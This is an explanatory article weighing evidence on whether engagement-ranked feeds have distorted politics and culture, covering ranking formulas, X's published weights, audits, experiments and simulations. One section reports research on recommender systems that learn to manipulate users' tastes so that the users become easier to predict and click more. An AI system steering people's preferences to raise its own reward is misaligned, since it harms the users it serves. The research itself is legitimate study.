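# Have recommendation algorithms distorted public culture? The evidence for and against

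## What does it mean to say that recommendation systems have distorted public culture?

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually with machine learning. These systems fill most of the feed on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, and they suggest films on Netflix and songs on Spotify. Many writers say they have distorted public culture, both in politics, by making citizens angrier and politicians more hostile, and in the arts, by making music and writing more alike. Some researchers who have looked for these effects dispute them. The two sides often argue about different things, because the charge combines several claims and leaves open what an undistorted culture would look like.

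### How a feed gets made

A recommendation system gathers candidate items, predicts how the user will respond to each one, and ranks them by those predictions. According to figures Twitter gave in 2023, users were posting about 500 million tweets a day, and for each request its system pulled roughly 1,500 candidates from a pool of hundreds of millions. A neural network then estimated the probabilities of ten reactions to each candidate, such as a like or a reply, and the system sorted the tweets by the resulting scores. Finally, it applied filters and added advertisements. The process took under a second and a half, and on average half of the timeline came from accounts the user did not follow.

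Instagram's main feed works in much the same way. In *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works*, Mosseri (2021), the head of the company, listed the five predictions that counted most: whether the user will spend a few seconds on a post, comment on it, like it, reshare it or tap on the poster's profile photo. Ordering items by such predictions is called engagement-based ranking. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, found that the large platforms' systems are far more alike than different. Nearly all predict a user's response from how similar users responded to similar posts.

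Recommendation systems rely mainly, but not entirely, on engagement. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges partly through viewer surveys. The systems' predictions are also less precise than their reputation suggests. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and users on TikTok with a little over 5%. He attributes this to people being hard to predict, and thinks the systems are powerful mainly in the aggregate, at finding posts that will interest a large audience or a particular niche.

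### From chronological to ranked feeds

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Facebook's history is more complicated than the usual account, in which platforms began with such feeds and later replaced them with ranked ones. Its News Feed started in 2006 as an algorithmic selection of friends' activity and had become purely a real-time stream by March 2009, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009). Ranking returned that October. In *Simplifying the Stream* (2009), a notice to outside developers, Facebook explained that an algorithm would now fill the News Feed with popular stories, chosen partly by their counts of likes and comments, while a separate Live Feed would carry recent posts. It advised developers who wanted to appear in the News Feed to make their stories "highly engaging".

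Twitter moved away from its reverse-chronological timeline in February 2016, and Instagram's ranked feed reached all its users that June (Owen, 2016). Instagram said it made the change because of information overload, with people missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Mosseri later wrote that this included almost half of the posts from close connections. YouTube's suggestions were already algorithmic by then, but in 2012 it had switched from favouring videos that attracted clicks to favouring those that lengthened the time people spent watching. TikTok, which ByteDance launched in 2016, was built around a ranked page of videos from strangers, so it never had to switch from a chronological feed.

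The ranking methods changed too. Facebook's 2010 formula used weights that engineers set by hand, with no machine learning. PPC Land reported that in January 2026 X published code for a system built on the same kind of neural network as a language model, adapted from xAI's Grok-1. A study of "the algorithm" therefore covers one version on one platform, and a finding from 2016 may not hold in 2026.

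### Where the claim came from

The worry about personalised media predates ranked social feeds. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned that people were gaining the power to filter out whatever they had not chosen. He was mainly describing services that people set up themselves, such as a newscast assembled from topics the viewer had selected. Of his seven examples, only the TiVo television recorder learned a viewer's tastes and made suggestions. He argued that a democracy needs citizens to encounter material they did not choose and to share some experiences, and that newspapers and broadcasters had supplied both.

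Sunstein also argued from psychology. When like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. He explained that they hear mostly arguments for their own side and adjust their positions to be well thought of. If people sorted themselves into like-minded groups online, he expected the groups' views to move further apart. Schudson, replying in *Boston Review*, called the concern "not misplaced" but exaggerated, because people also get their common experience from everyday life, and he saw no sign of that shrinking.

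Ten years later, the activist Eli Pariser argued that software, rather than the user, was choosing what the user saw. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview published the day his book of the same name came out, he said that automatic filters build each user a personal universe of information out of whatever that user is most likely to click. He considered a Like a poor guide to what people would want to see and a worse one to what they need to see. Abolishing ranking would remove most of Pariser's problem but leave Sunstein's untouched, because people could still subscribe only to their own side.

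Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made the broadest form of the claim in *Optimizing for Engagement*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Harris (2019) argued that persuasive technology steers the attention of two billion people and "has taken control of the pen of human history". The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), which included interviews with Harris, brought a similar case to a mass audience. In *What The Social Dilemma Gets Wrong* (2020), Facebook compared its algorithms to those of dating apps, Amazon and Netflix itself, and objected that the film relied on people who had left the industry years before. Facebook had an obvious interest in saying so, but Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist, told Business Insider that he broadly agreed with the company's argument (Hamilton, 2020, *Facebook laces into Netflix documentary 'The Social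 Dilemma'*).

Some critics also softened their position. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, listed political radicalization among the side effects of these systems. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". Much of the best experimental work came later.

### Five claims in one

The general charge breaks into five narrower ones, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

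- Ranking changes what people see. A researcher can check this by comparing two feeds for the same person.
- Ranking changes what people believe or feel, for instance how warmly they regard the other party. This takes a survey or some measure of behaviour as well as a record of the feed.
- Ranking changes how people picture others, so that they overestimate how extreme or hostile their fellow citizens are. Here the researcher needs to know both the guess and the truth.
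- Ranking changes what people post, publish or make, because they learn what it rewards. This is a supply effect, and the people to study are politicians, journalists and musicians more than their audiences.
- Ranking changes how whole societies develop, through elections, trust in institutions or the general tone of public life.

The claim that social media damages users' mental health is a different one. Narayanan also treats it separately, as a harm to individuals rather than to society.

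Evidence for one of the five is not evidence for another. People may scroll past a lot of hostile material without changing their opinions. A study that finds no change in users' opinions also doesn't rule out the supply effect. If a member of parliament learns that insults spread further than policy and starts using them, the insults reach television viewers who have never opened the app. Narayanan makes a similar argument about institutions. Science, journalism and art each have their own ways of judging quality, developed over decades or centuries. He argues that ranking ignores these and so weakens the institutions that come to depend on it for an audience. He notes that many people have observed this in news, and claims that it is happening to every other institution too, to varying degrees.

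### Distorted compared with what?

Calling something distorted implies a comparison, and writers on this subject use at least four, often without stating them.

Amplification, in the technical sense, means showing a post to more people, or higher up, than a stated comparison feed would. Experimenters mostly use the chronological feed as the comparison. It is easy to define, platforms can switch it on for some users and not others, and Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists it as a view that any user can still choose. But showing the newest posts first is also a ranking rule. It favours accounts that post often, and Narayanan points out that it too lets the popular get more popular and passes on users' biases about whom to listen to. A difference between the two feeds therefore measures the algorithm's effect relative to another imperfect ranking.

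Sunstein used edited newspapers and the evening news as his basis for comparison. He valued editors because they put subjects people had not chosen in front of large audiences, not because he thought editors were unbiased. By that standard, a chronological feed of posts from like-minded friends also distorts public culture. Another basis for comparison is life without social media, which people can try by deactivating their accounts.

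The last candidate is what users say they want, rather than what their clicks suggest. Vendrov and Nixon go further and ask what users would choose with more information and more time to think. This standard is attractive but very hard to measure. It also differs from Pariser's standard of what citizens need to see. He wanted readers to hear about the war in Afghanistan even though few clicked on it, but a reader might still prefer to read about football after long reflection.

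The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 20% of the political posts in someone's chronological feed come from the other side, compared with 30% in their ranked feed and 50% of the political articles in a general newspaper. Ranking has broadened this person's reading relative to the chronological feed but narrowed it relative to the newspaper.

### Access, platform and ranking

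People in this debate also conflate three possible causes. The first is internet access, which gives people cheap news, more choice and a way to find others who think as they do. The second is the social platform, with its follower counts, comment threads and share buttons. The third is ranking, the only one that is part of the recommendation system.

It matters to separate the effects of ranking from those of the rest of the platform because posts can also spread through the share button. In the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter let users reshare a post. Once they did, a post could pass from person to person and reach millions without any ranking, and Twitter worked almost entirely this way until 2016. Viral outrage on Twitter in 2014 was therefore a product of the platform and its users. Similarly, the ranking in Facebook's News Feed cannot have started a trend that was well under way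 before the feed launched in 2006, though it may have sped the trend up later.

Studies differ in which of the three they vary:

| What changes | Internet access | Social platform | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband reaches a region | Changes | Usually changes | May change |
| A person deactivates an account | Same | Changes | Changes |
| A person moves to a chronological feed | Same | Same | Changes |

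Only the last row isolates ranking. Evidence from the other two may be perfectly sound and still say little about algorithms.

Narayanan objects to drawing these lines too sharply. He thinks most of the troubles of social media arise from interactions between people and algorithms, so it is a mistake to ask whether the users or the software is to blame. In one simulation, he took a post that would have spread to most of a network and lowered each user's chance of seeing it. A 10% cut hardly affected the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it about tenfold because the chain of resharing died out. The effect of a ranking change therefore depends on the network. This is a good reason not to expect the algorithm to have one fixed effect, but researchers can still ask what happens on a given platform when only the ranking changes.

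### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to different feeds at random. With enough people, the groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them comes from the feed. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which Twitter kept one group of users on a reverse-chronological timeline while another received the personalised one. This is the best method for identifying causes, but it has two weaknesses that matter for this subject.

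The more serious problem is that an experiment compares people who live in the same society. Suppose ranking has made politicians nastier, and this has cooled everyone's feelings towards the other party by five degrees on a hundred-degree scale. Users with the ranked feed and users with the chronological feed have both cooled by five degrees, since they all hear the same politicians. If the ranked feed adds one more degree of cooling, the experiment will measure an effect of only one degree. Narayanan concludes that experiments on individual users cannot measure collective harms even in theory.

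The other weakness is that most experiments last weeks or months, and short-run results can mislead. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

Audits show only what a system recommends to accounts that behave in a certain way. Researchers set up automated accounts, or recruit volunteers who share their screens or browsing records, and note the recommendations. This method cannot establish what viewers think of the material, and an automated account that clicks on every suggestion may follow a path that few people take.

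To study effects on whole communities, researchers use natural experiments, in which an outside event gives one group a technology before another. For example, broadband may reach one county years before its neighbour because of terrain. Comparing the two counties captures supply effects and local conversation, which a user-level experiment misses. But it relies on the assumption that the counties would otherwise have developed alike, and it rarely separates the effects of ranking from the other effects of broadband.

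Feedback is also a problem for all three methods. Users' choices train the system, and its recommendations shape their next choices, which train it again. Pedreschi and colleagues observe that researchers usually have records of what users chose, but not of what the system showed them beforehand or how often the company retrained it. Without those records, it is hard to tell how much the recommendations changed users' tastes and how much they reflected them.

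### How to read the size of an effect

Researchers report many of these results in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely people differ on some outcome, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the SD. For example, men's heights in a typical country have an SD of about seven centimetres, so an effect of 0.1 SD is like making every man about seven millimetres taller. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the population to the 54th percentile, 0.2 SD to the 58th and 0.5 SD to the 69th.

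Studies of political feeling often use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarization is the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees, and if a new feed raises the second rating to 22, the gap shrinks by two degrees. It helps to check whether a study reports the gap or only the rating of the other party. Dividing a change in degrees by the standard deviation (SD) of the ratings converts it to SD units, so if the SD is 20 degrees, a two-degree change is 0.1 SD.

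A null result means that the researchers detected no effect, but there may still be a small one. The margin of error shows how large it could be. An estimate of zero with a range from −0.03 to +0.03 standard deviations rules out anything sizeable, while a range from −0.3 to +0.3 rules out very little.

An average effect also doesn't show how the change was distributed. An effect of 0.05 SD may mean that everyone shifted by that amount, or that one person in twenty shifted by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. A small shift in the average also makes a larger proportional difference at the extremes. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of people lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the whole curve moves up by 0.1 SD, about 2.9% lie beyond the same point, so the number of people with scores that high grows by roughly a quarter.

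## Why would a system that predicts engagement change what people see or want?

To turn its predictions into an order, an engagement-based ranking system usually gives each post a score. It multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

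Twitter published its formula in the spring of 2023, along with much of its recommendation code. Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) notes that no major platform had done this before. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights after an early revision as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

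Suppose the system is choosing between a holiday photo and a provocative opinion. It predicts a 10% chance that the user will like the photo and a 1% chance that they will reply to it, so the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. The opinion has a 3% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.06 = 0.825. The system ranks the opinion first, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it.

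The formula counts a reply from a delighted reader the same as one from a furious reader, and nothing in it refers to anger or politics. Any effect on the tone of the feed therefore depends on what people tend to reply to and how much weight the formula gives replies.

A reply or a click is also an unreliable guide to what someone wants. Many people regret the time they spend on platforms, and the common explanation is that companies care about profit more than users' happiness. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) think the problem goes deeper, because platforms infer what users want from what users do, and people's behaviour is often inconsistent with their preferences. If so, even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could misjudge what they want.

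### What X has published since

Companies change these weights often. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an early analysis of the 2023 release by NYU's CSMaP research centre, put the weight of a reply at 27 times that of a retweet, twice the ratio in the revised list. In January 2026, Elon Musk promised that X (formerly Twitter) would update its published code every four weeks, according to PPC Land. X released the working weights on 13 August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, put the codebase at 10 to 15 times its previous size.

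In the new list, as Social Media Today reported it, a like still counts for 0.5 and a repost for 1, but a reply has fallen to 5. Copying a post's link counts for 20. The negative weights are much larger: −31 for blocking the author, −43 for tapping "not interested", −59 for muting and −234 for reporting the post. With these weights, the holiday photo scores 0.10 and the provocative opinion 0.315. However, if the model predicts a 0.1% chance that the user will report the opinion, the opinion's score drops by 0.234 to 0.081, below the photo's.

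JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions. The formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score. The model makes about sixty predictions per post, and further rules then adjust the total. For instance, posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score.

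One of the sixty predictions is how long the viewer will look at the post. The 2023 formula appeared to leave this out, and Narayanan approved, because people stare at trashy material they would never share. The 2026 code gives it a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

X has also changed how it treats replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). He said X had responded by giving the predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts. JOPR found a smaller change in the code, which adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making it four times as large. The bonus applies only to original posts between people who follow each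 other.

Even complete code would leave much unexplained. In 2023 Twitter withheld its trained models and the data used to train them, for privacy reasons, so outsiders could not work out why a given tweet had reached a given person. X now says that outsiders can run its ranker. But Narayanan points out that a post's reach also depends on how users respond, so a post with four times the score won't necessarily reach four times as many people.

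### Russell's stronger claim

In the account so far, the system selects posts to suit users as they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went much further in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns both what users like and how to make them more predictable, because it can then reliably show them things they will click on. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he wrote, so the algorithm pushes people towards the extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, along with the potential end of the European Union and NATO.

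Whether an algorithm would learn to change people's tastes depends on what its training rewards. Take a moderate reader who sees one article per session and clicks on 30% of moderate articles and 20% of extreme ones. Suppose three sessions of extreme articles would change this reader's tastes so that they clicked on 50% of extreme articles from then on.

A system trained to predict the next click shows a moderate article, which has a 30% chance of a click, rather than an extreme one, which has a 20% chance. If it does this in all ten sessions, it can expect 3 clicks. A system trained to maximise total clicks over the ten sessions can do better by showing extreme articles from the start. It expects only 0.6 clicks from the first three sessions, but 3.5 from the other seven, because by then the reader is more likely to click on extreme articles. That makes 4.1 in all. Its training therefore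 rewards it for changing the reader, even though nobody asked for that and the system has no concept of politics.

The second system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It will learn to change the reader only if its objective includes later sessions, its training credits early recommendations with the clicks that come afterwards, and the change in the reader is real and large enough to stand out from the noise.

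A next-click system may still change people. If the reader already clicked slightly more on extreme articles, the system would show plenty of them, and the reader's tastes might shift as a result. But it would never show an article the reader is less likely to click today to get more clicks from that reader next month.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a recommender can shift between the two kinds of system more easily than it seems. It can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive to change users is *present* whenever doing so would improve performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the training method gives the learner no way to discover this, as is normally the case when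 training for the next click, and *revealed* if the learner would discover it given enough capacity and experience.

They then added an outer training loop around the ordinary one. In population-based training, several copies of a system learn side by side. At intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to their settings. Each copy still learns only from its immediate results, but a copy that happens to make its environment easier will score well at the next comparison, so the outer loop selects for it.

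In one test, Krueger and colleagues trained learners to predict two random numbers that average zero. The right answer is always zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable in future and so easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way guessed zero, while many trained with the outer loop guessed above 0.5 for that number. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users. It therefore shows what an outer loop does when such effects exist, but not how strong they are in real people.

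A company running a real platform can create an outer loop without intending to. If engineers test several versions of a ranking formula for months and keep the one that brings most people back, they are selecting on long-run results, even if every version only predicts immediate reactions. This selection is slower and cruder than population-based training, but it works in the same direction. Krueger and colleagues also point out that a service can make its audience more predictable without persuading anyone. Inflammatory content may drive moderate users away, and the system then becomes more accurate because the remaining users are easier to predict.

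In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Russell, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by steering people towards those tastes. The researchers then trained one recommender to maximise engagement over ten steps and another to maximise it one step at a time.

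The long-horizon recommender earned more engagement than the step-by-step one, 7.49 against 5.71, and drove users into a narrow band of tastes far from where they began. The step-by-step recommender pushed them the same way, but less. The team also estimated how much users would have valued the same items if their tastes had never changed. By that measure, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the step-by-step one 1.99. Users of the long-horizon recommender had come to like items that would have had almost no value to them before their tastes changed.

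As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues tried rewarding a long-horizon recommender for choosing items that would still appeal to users with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed on random recommendations. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21. A company that adopted this method would lose about 30% of the engagement it was trying to maximise, at least in this simulation.

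*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result in a political version of the problem. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more often. All these results support a conditional version of Russell's claim, that a system will tend to shift users' tastes if its recommendations can move them in a profitable direction and it plans far enough ahead.

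### Do real platforms plan ahead?

Some recommendation systems do plan ahead, to a degree. Carroll and colleagues describe optimising long-term engagement as a growing trend, usually through reinforcement learning, and cite work led by YouTube and Meta that brought significant gains in real use. Facebook engineers have also described using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. But planning over a few minutes or days is very different from planning a change in someone's politics, and companies have published little about how far ahead their systems plan.

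X's published formula looks myopic by comparison. The predictions JOPR describes all concern what a viewer will do with the post in front of them, such as liking it or following its author. The way X's engineers choose the weights may still form an outer loop.

Practical difficulties also give reason to doubt that current systems have learned Russell's strategy. Changing a person's tastes is slow and uncertain, while showing them something they already like brings a click at once. Users engage with so few of the posts they are shown that a small future gain in engagement from changing their tastes would be hard to detect in the data. A system may also learn to raise later viewing by introducing people to channels with many follow-up videos, which gives them new information rather than changing what they want.

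Carroll, Russell and two colleagues conceded that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Three years earlier, Russell's book had presented the same process as already under way, with consequences for whole continents. The theory is a good reason to check what long-horizon systems do, but Russell wrote in the book with much more confidence than the evidence justified.

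### How much should a plausible story count for?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a broader objection in 2021 after reading several popular arguments for worrying about recommendation systems and finding them unconvincing. Many of the supposed problems seemed to him to predate the systems. He was also struck by an exchange in which an interviewer pointed out to Tristan Harris that WhatsApp has had bad effects without a recommendation algorithm. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and seemed to treat this as support for his case, but it suggests that something other than ranking was to blame.

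Shah mainly argued that armchair theories do little better than chance on questions as complicated as a technology's effect on billions of people, and that even data of middling quality should outweigh them. One commenter replied that some of the theories were plausible enough to believe until data contradicted them. Another thought it was obviously worrying that companies were spending billions to train systems that keep people on their platforms. Shah answered that this was a reason to investigate the hypothesis, but not enough to conclude that it was likely true.

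He is right that we can't infer the size of an effect, or even its direction, from incentives alone. Engagement might be highest when people are angry, or when they are watching cooking videos. But his argument is equally a reason to doubt confident claims that the systems are harmless, and he did not claim to know that they were.

Shah also distinguished polarization as a side effect of optimising for engagement from tools deliberately built to persuade, which people often confuse. He thought the side effect was possible but far from established, since polarization could be rising for other reasons. He was confident that people could eventually build persuasive tools if they tried, and thought the open questions were whether they would and what would follow. Evidence about one does not settle the other. Russell's scenario fits neither category neatly, because the algorithm would be optimising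 for a change in the user although no person had set out to persuade anyone.

### How ranking could favour extremes without planning

An algorithm can produce side effects without any planning. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple mechanism and tests it on people. The algorithm ranks articles by a running popularity count, in which a click adds one point and a like or share adds a bonus. When the ranking is personalised, a user's points count only towards the list shown to their own political group (left, centre or right).

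They first measured how people respond to a fixed list. Each of 432 Americans saw ten articles about the same event, in random order, on each of four contested topics, and clicked on one per topic. Three habits emerged:

- Position mattered a little. Moving up one place made an article about 9% more likely to get the click, which means that the top article had roughly 2.2 times the chance of the tenth.
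- People preferred articles that matched their own stance. Those at the extremes chose them about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and those in the centre about twice as often.
- People at the extremes were readier to like or share what they had read. About half did so, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

These habits form a loop. People with extreme views like and share more, so articles that appeal to them collect more bonus points and rise in the ranking. Moderates on the same side then see those articles near the top and click them more often, which pushes the articles up further. In simulations based on the measured habits, both personalisation and the bonus made the clicked articles more extreme and moved left and right further apart. Personalisation had the stronger effect.

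The team then ran the loop with 1,534 people, whose clicks changed the list that later participants saw. Some used a shared ranking based on clicks alone, and others used a fully personalised one with a large bonus for likes and shares. With the personalised ranking, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2 in the list shown to right-leaning users. People in the centre showed no significant change.

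This experiment is better evidence than a story or a pure simulation because real people supplied the behaviour at every step, but it has clear limits. A like or share was worth 100 extra points, a far stronger reward than a click. The bonus and the personalisation were switched on together, so only the simulations separate their effects. Participants had to choose one of ten articles on a political event, whereas on a real platform they could have scrolled on to another subject. There were only three independent runs for each topic and version, so the statistical significance depends on treating clicks within a run as at least partly separate observations.

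The study also measured only what people read, not what they believed afterwards. The field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X test whether a different feed changes attitudes.

### Similar patterns with little or no ranking

Even if engagement-based ranking does produce segregated audiences and prominent extremists, both might also arise without it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile drawn from a survey of American voters. The users could write posts about the news, repost other users' posts and follow one another.

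The users soon sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows staying within a group. That is an average of −0.84 on an index where −1 means every follow is within a group and 0 means an even split. A tenth of users held at least three-quarters of all follower links, and a tenth of posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was close to zero.

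Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. However, their basic platform did use a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts they followed, and the other half consisted of widely reposted posts from strangers.

A variant that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order is therefore a better test. Inequality in followers fell sharply, with the most-followed user averaging 56 followers instead of 203, but segregation by party did not fall. The link between partisanship and influence became stronger, which the researchers suggest may be because extreme posts stood out more against a neutral background. In this model, ranking by popularity caused much of the inequality in followers, but the simulated users divided by party even without it.

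The other changes helped a little or not at all. Showing people more posts from the opposing party had little effect because they kept engaging with their own side. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning reduced the advantage of partisan users and slightly increased follows across party lines, but it also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

The proposed explanation is that people repost what provokes a reaction, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the network grows around the most provocative users. This fits the viral outrage on Twitter before 2016. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one may therefore not undo the patterns that critics blame on ranking, because people would still follow the same accounts.

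The simulation is good evidence only to the extent that language models behave like people. A model asked to play a committed Republican may follow other Republicans because it has learned a stereotype, and real people may be less consistent. Larooij and Törnberg, who present their findings as a starting point for further work, got similar patterns with two other language models, but those models could share the same bias. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation with 13,835 such agents, in which adding verified news to feeds raised engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of humans. This offers some reassurance, but it tests only how agents respond to a changed feed over 20 steps, which is a much easier test than whether they would build the same network of followers as real people.

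## Do ranked feeds show people more hostile and partisan content?

Audits directly measure what ranking does to real feeds, whereas simulated users provide only indirect evidence. Two of the most detailed audits examined Twitter, now X.

### Anger on Twitter in 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers separately fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

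Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. For each tweet, they said which emotions they thought the author was expressing, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said how partisan they thought the tweet was, whether they thought the author was hostile to the opposing side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

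| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
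| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The differences look smaller as percentages. Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Ranking therefore raised both shares by about a fifth, but the accounts these people followed already posted many angry political tweets.

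Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the ranked feed, which were all four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their formulas and keep the ones that bring people back. Since readers may misjudge an author's tone, especially when they dislike the author's politics, the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels produced the same pattern.

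The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, with 56% Democrats against 43% in a national survey. But the main political effects held for left-leaning and right-leaning participants separately, except that the ranked feed did not significantly change how left-leaning participants felt about their own side.

Other audits of Twitter show that "the algorithm promotes toxic content" is too loose a summary of this research. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), as summarised in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), found that ranking lowered the rate of abusive tweets in people's feeds. People with the ranked feed still saw more abuse in total, presumably because they spent longer on Twitter. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the ranked feed contained less news, and that the news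 came from less extreme sources. Neither result directly contradicts the findings of Milli's team, since a tweet can be angry without being abusive and partisan without linking to a news site.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet Milli's participants only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This is good evidence that, as Kleinberg and his co-authors argue, behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want.

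Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than those chosen by Twitter's ranking, and they made readers happier.

Most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the opponents as before, so people seem to object to partisan attacks mainly when their own side is the target. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

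Twitter's algorithm showed people more political tweets from the other side, the opposite of a filter bubble. In the chronological feed, 48% of political tweets came from the reader's own side and 11% from the other side. In the ranked feed, the shares were 50% and 16%, so the extra partisan tweets mostly displaced moderate ones. The ranked feed still made readers feel worse about their opponents.

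The echo chamber effect may be avoidable. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favor of tweets that didn't express hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts from the other side, though this study doesn't show whether users would want them.

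### Posts that clash with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X promotes posts that fit what its users care about. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's ranked "For You" feed and their feed of posts from accounts they followed.

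Participants also answered a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which include tradition, caring, dominance and hedonism. A language model trained on human ratings scored the posts for the same values. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed.

X gave the largest boosts to posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society. It demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability, concern for all people or a desire to protect nature.

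To measure how well this suited users, the team compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which X amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's values and the posts of the accounts they followed, and −0.15 between their values and what the algorithm amplified. Users had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but from those accounts the algorithm slightly favoured posts expressing values the users ranked lower.

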